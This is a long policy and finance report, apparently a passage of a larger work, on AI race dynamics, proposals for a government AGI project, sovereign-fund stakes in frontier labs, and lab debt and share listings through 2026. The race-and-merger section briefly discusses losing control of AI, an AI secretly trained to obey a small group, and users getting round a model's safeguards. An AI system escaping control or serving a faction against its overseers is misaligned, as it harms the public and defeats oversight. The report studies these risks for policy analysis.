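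This seems to support merging the American labs, but a merger would still leave at least one Chinese rival and might increase enmity. With five teams that know each other's capabilities, µ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 67%. Reducing them to two teams lowers the risk to 42%, but if enmity then doubles to 1, it rises back to 67%. If both sides saw the merger as part of a race for world dominance, the added enmity could easily cancel its safety benefit.

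The model also assumes that precautions have no downside except lost speed and always work if a team takes enough of them, which makes a lone team perfectly safe. It does not cover a monopoly that is careless or under political pressure. It also assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes.

Later models partly agree. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three companies race, and removing the contest between them achieves most of what full coordination would, though the inputs are illustrative. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models only two companies, which can slow down or race at any time. When the danger is moderate, racing and slowing down are both stable outcomes,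 so the companies may still race if each expects the other to.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China could not tolerate a US government project to build superintelligence and would have a reason to stop it early. If the project succeeded, the United States could dominate China, and if the United States lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

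It could use insiders or hackers to quietly spoil a training run, disable cooling or power with cyberattacks, or hit the data centre with missiles. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. A project in the American desert would be visible from space, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They want governments to stabilise it by agreeing on inspections, putting data centres far from cities and making clear what would provoke an attack.

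Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that data centres are vulnerable. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, treat Iran's drones as an example of how a state can reduce a rival's AI capacity. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a particular training run. For the threat to deter anyone, China would have to know when a project was becoming dangerous and be willing to risk American retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining such thresholds among the hard problems.

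Their argument also applies to private labs, some of which they describe as corporate Manhattan Projects for superintelligence. A company close to superintelligence would threaten China as much as a government project would. A government project is worse mainly because of its declared aim, and the commission had used the word "racing" in the first line of its proposal.

### Would a single project be safer?

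Forethought, a research group in Oxford, weighed these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but was very unsure.

Security is probably the best reason for state involvement. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before those defences were ready. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former state hackers, also warns that a national project would not be easy to secure. The Manhattan Project was extremely secretive,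 yet Soviet spies still obtained the design of the bomb. The government could also protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves, so better security is a much stronger argument for state help than for merging the labs.

The effect of a merger on racing is also mixed. Forethought accepts that western labs would race less if they merged, but notes that competition also gives labs reasons to publish safety research and examine each other's systems. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to be careful, unless China responded with a merger of its own. Stopping a merged project for safety's sake would also be politically difficult if Congress had funded it to beat China.

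Military priorities could make officials accept more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a government in a close race would tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton was also working on a military project, so military control need not lead to recklessness. But physicists could calculate the risk of ignition, and nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

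Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which weakens public debate about the dangers. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of rivals' capabilities reduces risk, but this doesn't justify hiding safety problems. A single secret project would also leave fewer independent experts able to discover, for example, that someone had trained the AI to obey a small group instead of the government. Forethought considers this one way a merger could make a coup easier.

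Careful design could reduce some of these dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct government control. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of a government AGI project, noting that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Forethought suggests limiting a project to training and safety testing while private companies sell access to its models. But Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was very powerful, because a government can drop its own rules more easily than it can recreate competitors.

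### The forecasts by December 2026

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI brings in over $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026 (Aschenbrenner) | Correct: Anthropic alone was earning at a yearly rate of about $67 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI's sales take the total past the mark |
| Frightening demonstrations, perhaps of autonomous hacking (Aschenbrenner) | Broadly correct: Anthropic at first gave its model Mythos only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws |
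| Washington asks in 2026 or 2027 whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project (Aschenbrenner) | Partly correct: a Senate draft bill mentions possible nationalisation, but officials mostly debate access to models and their release |
| A government project under way by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs merged (Aschenbrenner) | Not yet due; the labs remain separate and private |
| Government control grows without a takeover (writers on soft nationalisation) | Correct so far |

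Aschenbrenner predicted the technology and the government's growing interest better than he predicted how the government would get involved. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs might finally make Washington act. According to The Cairo Review, the June 2026 order against Anthropic instead followed a report that users could get round a model's safeguards. Congress has not created the programme the commission wanted. President Trump compared the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but it uses AI for scientific research and does not take over any lab.

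Writers who expected soft nationalisation came closest to what happened. By late 2026 the government had used export and procurement law against a lab and arranged early access to new models, and President Trump had shown interest in public shareholdings. Some of these writers had also expected Washington to avoid measures that would set American AI companies back, but the June order temporarily took Anthropic's best models off the market.

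Forethought revised its paper in March 2025 and still thought that merging western AGI projects would probably be harmful. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought published as unfinished work, examines projects that several governments would share. In a Forethought podcast about the series, the researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments set up in 1964. Under that model, countries would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, much like a telephone network, and membership and voting rules would decide how much say each country had.

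## Mid-2025 to late 2026: sovereign funds in the largest funding rounds

While Americans debated whether their government should own AI labs, state funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Singapore joined funding rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns. The funds seldom disclosed how much they paid, so it is hard to show how much the labs needed their money.

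### Who joined which round

In a funding round, a company usually sells new shares to a group of investors at one price. The lead investors negotiate the terms, and the others invest on much the same terms.

Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the American firm ICONIQ. The w.media article *QIA invests in Anthropic as part of US$ 13 billion fundraise* (2025) listed two state funds among the significant investors, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. Anthropic raised another $30 billion in February 2026, and named GIC as joint leader of that round and MGX as one of five co-leaders (Anthropic, 2026). GIC (2026) said its investment built on a significant one in the earlier round.

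Four American firms led the $65 billion round in May, with GIC among six co-leaders. According to Anthropic, the total included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, so other investors supplied about $50 billion. The announcement named MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, but not QIA. QIA (2026) announced separately that it had invested for the third round in a row.

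OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 was larger than Anthropic's three rounds combined. In *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, Deutscher (2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon among the backers, along with about two dozen others. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised $110 billion of the total, which left at most $12 billion for everyone else, including any state fund.

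OpenAI received the first $11 billion of another round in November, which MGX had reportedly been in talks to join. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a group of investors from the UAE took part.

| Round | Amount | Valuation | State-owned investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | MGX |
| xAI, late 2024 | $6 billion | Not announced | MGX, QIA, Oman Investment Authority |
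| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | GIC, QIA |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion, paid to staff for their shares | $500 billion | MGX |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | Not announced | MGX, QIA, Humain |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX already held shares |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek |
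| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | A group from the UAE |

The only firm figure for a state investor's own payment in these rounds is the $3 billion that Humain, the Saudi AI company, put into xAI. QIA confirmed its 2025 investment in Anthropic but did not disclose the amount, as Maceda reported. Two days before Anthropic announced the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $900 million would have been only 3% of the round, which MGX helped to lead.

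MGX now owns part of three competing labs. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* notes that people in the industry often see investing in one as taking sides. A state that wants good relations with whichever lab wins has a reason to invest in all of them, but so does an ordinary investor who can't predict the winner.

### What the $404 billion measures

IE University's researchers, who collected the broadest data on these investments, counted 391 by sovereign funds between July 2024 and December 2025, in deals worth $404 billion. They counted more in the previous eighteen months, 473, but those deals were worth only $211 billion.

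IE University's $404 billion total generally counts the full value of each deal a fund joined, including other investors' money, because few funds publish the size of their own investments. In October 2025, for example, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund joined a $55 billion purchase of the games company Electronic Arts. The total includes the full $55 billion, though the fund itself reportedly paid around $20 billion.

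Four sovereign funds joined a $10 billion round at the data-software company Databricks in December 2024. The round counts as four investments but adds $10 billion to the overall total only once. But the ranking of funds credits each of the four with the full $10 billion. Counting shared rounds this way brings the sum of the funds' individual totals to about $496 billion.

This method makes MGX's investments look especially large. Its nine deals were two in OpenAI, two in Databricks, and one each in xAI, Stargate, the data-centre company Khazna, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and TikTok's American business. IE University puts their combined value at $41.5 billion, although the values it lists add up to about $46.5 billion. If Anthropic's February 2026 round had fallen inside the period, it would have added $30 billion to MGX's total, though MGX probably invested less than $1 billion.

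AI, data centres and chips made up $118.5 billion of the $404 billion, or 29%. The rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI came to $32.2 billion, about 8% of the total. That $32.2 billion includes $6.6 billion in October 2025 that went to current and former OpenAI staff selling their own shares, so it did not fund chips, though it may have helped OpenAI keep its researchers.

IE University concludes that the largest AI rounds no longer close without sovereign capital, but the data show only that sovereign funds nearly always take part, not that the rounds need them. Anthropic's February round grew from a planned $20 billion or more to $30 billion, so it may well have had enough willing investors without MGX. The case that the round needed GIC is stronger, because a lead investor that helps set the price can persuade others to invest. Settling the question would require knowing how much each fund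 invested and how many investors the labs turned away.

### Joining after success

Sovereign funds are much more common among the shareholders of very valuable private companies. In IE University's data, they had backed 62% of private companies worth more than $50 billion (about 17 of only 27), but 7% of those worth $1 billion to $2 billion. These percentages are rough, since applying them to every size group gives more than 200 companies with sovereign backing, while the study's own count is 135.

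State funds can invest in a company early or wait until it is well known. To see which was more common, the researchers took 1,171 venture deals from 2020 to 2025 and checked when each company first reached a value of $1 billion. In 220 of the deals, the company is now worth at least that much. The fund invested before the company reached $1 billion in 35 of those deals and afterwards in the other 185, or 84%. Most of the early investments came less than a year before the company reached that value.

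This doesn't necessarily mean that the funds choose badly. In earlier rounds, 4.7% of their deals were in companies later valued at over $1 billion, which is close to the usual rate for specialist venture firms. Singapore's Temasek made 24 of the 39 early investments (counting a deal with two funds twice), while GIC and Mubadala made six each. Most other funds made none. A fund that normally invests hundreds of millions of dollars at a time can't easily take part in a young company's $20 million round.

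The Gulf funds therefore did little to discover the frontier labs. They invested at high prices, when the labs needed more money than most other investors could provide. By then founders and early investors had also settled how the labs would be run, which left latecomers less to negotiate. France's Bpifrance is an exception. It invested in Mistral's first round in June 2023, weeks after three researchers founded the company.

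### What a small stake brings

At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, an investment of $10 billion buys 0.8% of the company:

$10 billion ÷ $1,250 billion = 0.008.

Even if the round reaches the $20 billion that OpenAI hopes for, its investors will together own only about 1.6% of the company. Microsoft invested $13.75 billion, most of it years earlier, and ended up with about 27%. That is roughly 2% per billion dollars, about 25 times what this round's investors would get.

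A stake also shrinks as a percentage whenever a lab sells new shares. A fund that invested $1 billion in Anthropic in September 2025, when the company was worth $183 billion, would have owned 0.55% of it. After the next two rounds, the fund would have owned about 0.47%, ignoring new shares for staff, though its stake would have been worth around $4.5 billion on paper. To keep its original percentage, it would have had to invest another $164 million in February 2026 and $355 million in May. This gives a fund a reason to invest in each new round, whatever its government wants from the company.

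With so few votes, any influence the state funds have must come from elsewhere, possibly from access to information. Private companies often agree to send large investors unpublished financial reports, and FTC staff found that at least one cloud company could follow its partner lab's weekly revenue. A shareholder in three rival labs could compare their growth and spending, which would help a government decide how many data centres to build. But the state funds' contracts are secret, and nobody has shown that MGX receives such figures from all three.

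Gulf states also want data centres on their own territory. MGX owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only OpenAI has agreed to use a large Emirati site. Anthropic still holds that frontier AI development belongs in the United States. Buying shares is therefore not enough to get a data centre, and the lab's policy and US chip exports probably matter more.

Large shareholders can also talk to a lab's managers privately. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Fortune wrote in *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (2026) that private lobbying by investors could affect how the company responded. But the six investors Fortune interviewed did not agree on what Anthropic should do. A fund chaired by a national security adviser might get a meeting without owning any shares, so it is hard to know how much of its access comes from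 the investment.

A fund has the most influence over a lab when the lab needs more money and other investors hesitate. According to 杨's account of Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI first hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but settled for less after AI shares fell sharply. A fund still willing to invest several billion dollars then could have asked for something in return, though there is no public evidence that the Emirati investors did. Anthropic, which recently held $131 billion, is in a much better position to refuse such a request.

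### Are these stakes passive?

None of the state funds has close to enough votes to control a lab. Under a 2018 law, however, CFIUS can review even a minority stake in a sensitive American company if the stake carries certain rights. A frontier lab probably counts as sensitive because it may have export-controlled technology and it holds personal data about a very large number of users.

| What the test asks | What is known about state funds in the labs |
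| --- | --- |
| Does the investor have more than 10% of the votes? | Very unlikely; 10% of OpenAI would now cost $125 billion |
| Does it have a board seat, an observer or a right to nominate one? | The announcements of Anthropic's 2026 rounds mention none |
| Can it see technical information that is not public? | Unknown, because the contracts are secret |
| Does it take part in decisions about sensitive technology? | Unknown; leading a round does not by itself give such a role |

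The stakes look passive on the public facts, and a government's wider ambitions would not change that on their own. MGX may well want Abu Dhabi to become a centre of AI, but if it has neither control nor any of the listed rights, CFIUS has little basis for a review. A side agreement giving the fund early technical briefings could give CFIUS a basis for one, even if the fund's stake were only 0.1%.

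The Trump administration has encouraged such investment. Its *America First Investment Policy*, a presidential memorandum from February 2025, said the United States would continue to welcome passive investments from all foreign persons. It describes passive stakes in terms close to the CFIUS test and also mentions non-voting shares. The memorandum promised faster reviews for investors from certain allied and partner countries who want more than a passive stake in advanced technology, provided they distance themselves from America's adversaries. The UAE was already moving G42 away from Chinese technology, so its funds were obvious candidates for the faster reviews.

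CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the fact that neither Anthropic nor QIA mentioned a review when announcing the rounds doesn't show whether one took place. Two cases involving AI chip companies give a better idea of how CFIUS treats Gulf investors. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Biden administration had made a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a small chip designer that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had also backed. In the other case, G42 and the chipmaker Cerebras notified CFIUS of G42's investment in Cerebras. They then changed the deal so that G42 would get non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction over it. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment, but the review had helped to delay its stock-market listing.

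G42 was also Cerebras's largest customer, so it still had influence after giving up its votes. Similarly, Abu Dhabi would keep the influence it gets from G42's data centre even if MGX's stake in OpenAI were entirely passive.

### Anthropic's change of policy on Gulf money

Anthropic now accepts money from Gulf investors, but in 2024 it ruled out Saudi buyers for the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. The reason was reportedly national security (CNBC, cited by The American Bazaar). A company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala agreed to buy about $500 million of these shares. The money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic itself was not yet using Gulf money. EnterpriseAM later called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026, but that description leaves out the Mubadala-linked purchase.

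By July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had decided to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. In a message to staff, which WIRED obtained and reported in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, he said he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He admitted that the deals would enrich dictators. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. But he said that making sure no bad person ever benefits was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

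Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control over AI. He still opposed large training sites in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to gain military dominance. He wanted investors who sought only a financial return. He recognized that the prospect of more money in later rounds would give them some influence over the company, and said it should resist that pressure.

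Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that the company had always wanted the supply chain for frontier AI on American soil, and that it also believed in sharing AI's benefits and served customers in the Middle East. He defended the policy on data centres but said little about why the policy on investors had changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier view that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

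QIA invested six weeks after the memo leaked. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital Anthropic had previously ignored. MGX invested in February 2026 and again in May. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic at first rejected the region's money on moral and security grounds. By then the company was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute.

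MGX said little about its own aims. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), it welcomed Anthropic's safety research, extra compute and new products in almost the same words as Anthropic's announcement.

The dispute returned in June 2026, just after Anthropic argued in a policy paper that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. In the Intercept article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accused the company of a double standard because the paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of Anthropic. Biddle acknowledged that the stake was probably small and its influence limited. Anthropic declined to comment.

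The criticism is fair as a point about openness. A company that asks governments to act against authoritarian AI should expect questions about its own authoritarian shareholders, and a short disclosure in the paper would have been easy. The criticism is less convincing as evidence that Anthropic has dropped its policy, because the company mainly objected to giving such governments control of chips and models, which a small shareholding does not do. But Amodei had already conceded the moral downside, and on the figures above, each billion dollars that Qatar invested in September 2025 was worth about $4.5 billion on paper by the following May.

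Amodei's worry about future rounds is the hardest part to check. If a fund asked for a local data centre and Anthropic refused, the public would probably never hear of it. The company has so far kept its large training sites out of the Gulf, which suggests it has not given in on the demand that mattered most to him.

### War and the supply of capital

The war with Iran in 2026 tested whether the labs could rely on Gulf money. In IE University's data, sovereign funds joined AI deals 38 times. The Gulf funds QIA, MGX and Mubadala accounted for 21 of those, and Singapore's GIC and Temasek for 12, so Singapore could not easily replace the Gulf funds if they withdrew.

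War can raise a Gulf government's income by pushing up oil prices, provided that tankers can still get out. But it also increases spending on air defence, repairs and support for local companies, which leaves less money for the government's fund to invest abroad. In June 2026, IE University warned that Gulf funds might turn towards projects at home, and cited the Saudi fund's withdrawal from LIV Golf, its professional golf league, as a sign of how quickly they can end foreign commitments. It considered a broad retreat a risk but not the most likely outcome.

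So far the Gulf funds have not retreated. MGX and QIA both joined Anthropic's May round, almost three months after Iranian strikes damaged data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Emirati investors joined OpenAI's round in November. But the funds may have invested less than they would have in peacetime. Anthropic's list of significant investors included QIA in February but not in May. This is only weak evidence that QIA invested less, because the May list was incomplete.

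Saudi Arabia had less money to spare. Humain, which had invested $3 billion in xAI early in the year, was looking for outside investors by September. OpenAI had to accept a smaller round that autumn, but the reported reason was the fall in AI shares rather than a shortage of Gulf money.

Norway may end up with one of the larger state holdings in the labs without joining any private funding round. Its fund invests mainly in listed companies and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If Anthropic listed at $1 trillion and the fund bought 1.5% of the company, the stake would be worth $15 billion.

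## Late 2025 to late 2026: debt, share listings and the question of a government rescue

The state funds bought shares, which a lab never has to repay. But labs and their suppliers also borrow, and they sign purchase commitments that fall due even if demand is too low. If a lab cannot pay, someone else has to take the loss. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the financing, and the White House rejected the idea the next day.

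### What lenders charge

In a January 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, examined lending by private credit funds. These funds lend investors' money directly to companies and normally hold the loans until they are repaid. Their outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit lending. Extrapolating from forecasts of data-centre spending, the researchers projected that these loans would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

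The average AI loan was $169 million, nearly twice the average for other loans. Yet lenders charged almost the same margin over the benchmark interest rate, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1. The difference remained insignificant after the economists adjusted for loan terms and the borrower's age and location. Lenders seem to regard AI companies as average risks, while share prices imply exceptional profits. According to the bulletin, either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much.

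The loan and share prices can be consistent. A lender gets the same interest however well the borrower does, so a company with an average risk of default and some chance of enormous profits should pay ordinary interest rates and have very expensive shares. The category also includes cloud and data companies that train no frontier models, so the result applies only loosely to the labs.

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a later BIS study, describes some of the borrowing as "shadow borrowing", because the debt works much like the cloud companies' own but largely stays off their balance sheets. Private credit funds and insurers supply much of the money, and banks lend to the vehicles that hold the debt, so all three could suffer losses. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reported that the large debt deal for Anthropic's Google-designed chips was also meant to stay off the balance sheet.

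### One dollar from Nvidia

Suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia has put $30 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon has put in $50 billion, according to *The economics of the AI boom*, an analysis on a personal research site.

Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for new OpenAI shares, and OpenAI spends it renting computing power from a cloud company. If the cloud company spends half of the rent on Nvidia chips, Nvidia gets 50 cents back. Making those chips might cost Nvidia 13 cents. Nvidia has then spent a net 63 cents on $1 of shares and can report 50 cents of sales. It records the shares as an asset, so the $1 does not count as a cost. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia has to write the shares off, perhaps years after it reported the sale.

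This can be ordinary vendor credit. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and those loans don't by themselves mean that demand is weak. The lending is harmless if the buyer could have borrowed elsewhere on similar terms and will repay the loan from its own sales. But it hides weak demand if the buyer needs the seller's money to make the purchase and the seller has to keep lending to maintain its sales. Lucent, an American maker of telecom equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion of finance by 2000. Many of them were young phone companies that soon went bankrupt, so Lucent lost both money on the loans and future customers.

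Anthropic looks like the ordinary case so far. Its purchase of costly short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 suggests it was short of capacity rather than customers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this expense turned a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. Anthropic also had enough cash to pay for the compute without its suppliers' help.

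Anthropic's oddest arrangement is with Broadcom, which leases it chip equipment and has offered to lend it the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $1 of rent this way, it would owe $1.54 after five years with yearly compounding. Such a loan could hide for a long time that a company can't pay its rent, but a company with plenty of cash has little reason to use it.

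OpenAI is harder to judge. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, but its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Revenue therefore covered about 48% of its operating costs. The growth suggests people want the product, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes some of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts. Investors still pay for much of its computing, and several of the largest also sell it that computing.

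### Thirteen years of revenue

OpenAI's purchase commitments reportedly exceeded $665 billion in July 2026. That is about 13 years of revenue at the end-of-September rate of about $50 billion a year, or nearly 17 years of annualized third-quarter revenue. *The economics of the AI boom* counts $1.15 trillion in commitments to suppliers, including about $350 billion to Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. That total is the sum of announced deals, and OpenAI can probably get out of some of them.

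The ratio is calculated as if revenue stops growing. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in the first year and grew by 50% a year, it would collect about $659 billion in five years, almost the whole $665 billion, but it would still have to pay for staff and everything else. The ratio also leaves out when each payment is due and whether OpenAI can cancel. Much better information on these points is available for Anthropic.

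Anthropic's prospectus, first published in October 2026 and later amended, lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is also about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The two companies' ratios are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Anthropic's ratio would be higher under OpenAI's method.

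Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate of $68 billion. It expects $451.6 billion to come due before the end of 2030, which leaves about half the total for later years. If the 2030 figure includes the first year, payments over the following three and a quarter years will average $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times current revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, so it could reach that level quite soon. But the company told investors to expect slower growth, and a price war would make the payments much harder to meet.

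The contracts also differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. The table combines the terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) with the higher Google minimum from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Ways out for Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and does not put it right |
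| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing, even if it needs less, though it pays only as the three companies deliver the capacity. Most of its own business customers pay by use, and at the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The minimum payments are about 26 times that amount.

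The contract with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, is the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceXAI can also end it with three months' notice. SpaceXAI sells competing models, and Anthropic will rent about $3.1 billion of computing a month from it once all the capacity is running.

### Owners who are also suppliers

Anthropic's main outside shareholders are its suppliers. Google held roughly 14% in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The investment agreements limit Google to 14.99% and Amazon to 12%, though each can waive its own limit. Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. State funds such as GIC, MGX and Temasek invested through the private funding rounds, probably with much smaller stakes.

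Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more through 2030, but it can delay the money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic is most likely to receive this money while its business is growing. If customers left, it might lose access to Google's money when it needed help paying its bills.

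The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which declared the company a supply-chain risk, could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus adds that the company's views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

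Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks the filing may have missed a more specific danger, that the government could take control for far less than the company's market value. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government seizes property, including shares. If a company has one class of shares, the market price is an obvious starting point for setting that compensation. The amount is less clear for Anthropic because the founders' special share carries most of the general votes but no claim on profits. The government might be able to seize that share cheaply, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

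### The listings

The rocket company SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. The sale initially raised $75 billion, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

Anthropic followed with a Nasdaq listing on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) said the offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to selling shareholders. The banks then took up their option on a further 147 million shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, new investors own about 6% of the company. Anthropic itself received roughly $92 billion before fees, about a tenth of its commitments.

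OpenAI has put off its listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to a September report (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was still trying to complete its latest private round (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

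Listing also brings in owners that did not choose the company, because many pension funds track a stock index and buy every company in it, usually in proportion to the value of its freely tradable shares. Norway's sovereign fund stays fairly close to such an index. At its usual 1.5%, it would hold about $1.4 billion of Anthropic at the offer price if only the newly sold shares counted, and $22.5 billion if every share counted. Staff and early investors usually have to wait some months before they can sell, and index-tracking funds have to buy more as those shares become tradable. Some indexes add a large new company within weeks, while others wait longer or require profits first.

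This is about as passive as state ownership gets. But it spreads the losses from a lab's failure to millions of pension savers, which gives politicians another reason to prevent it. The new money also makes failure less likely, because Anthropic can use it to pay suppliers and lenders in a bad year.

### The "backstop" remark

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private investors and perhaps the government to pay for its chips. She spoke of a federal backstop, or guarantee, that would lower the company's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against the same equipment. At the time Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year.

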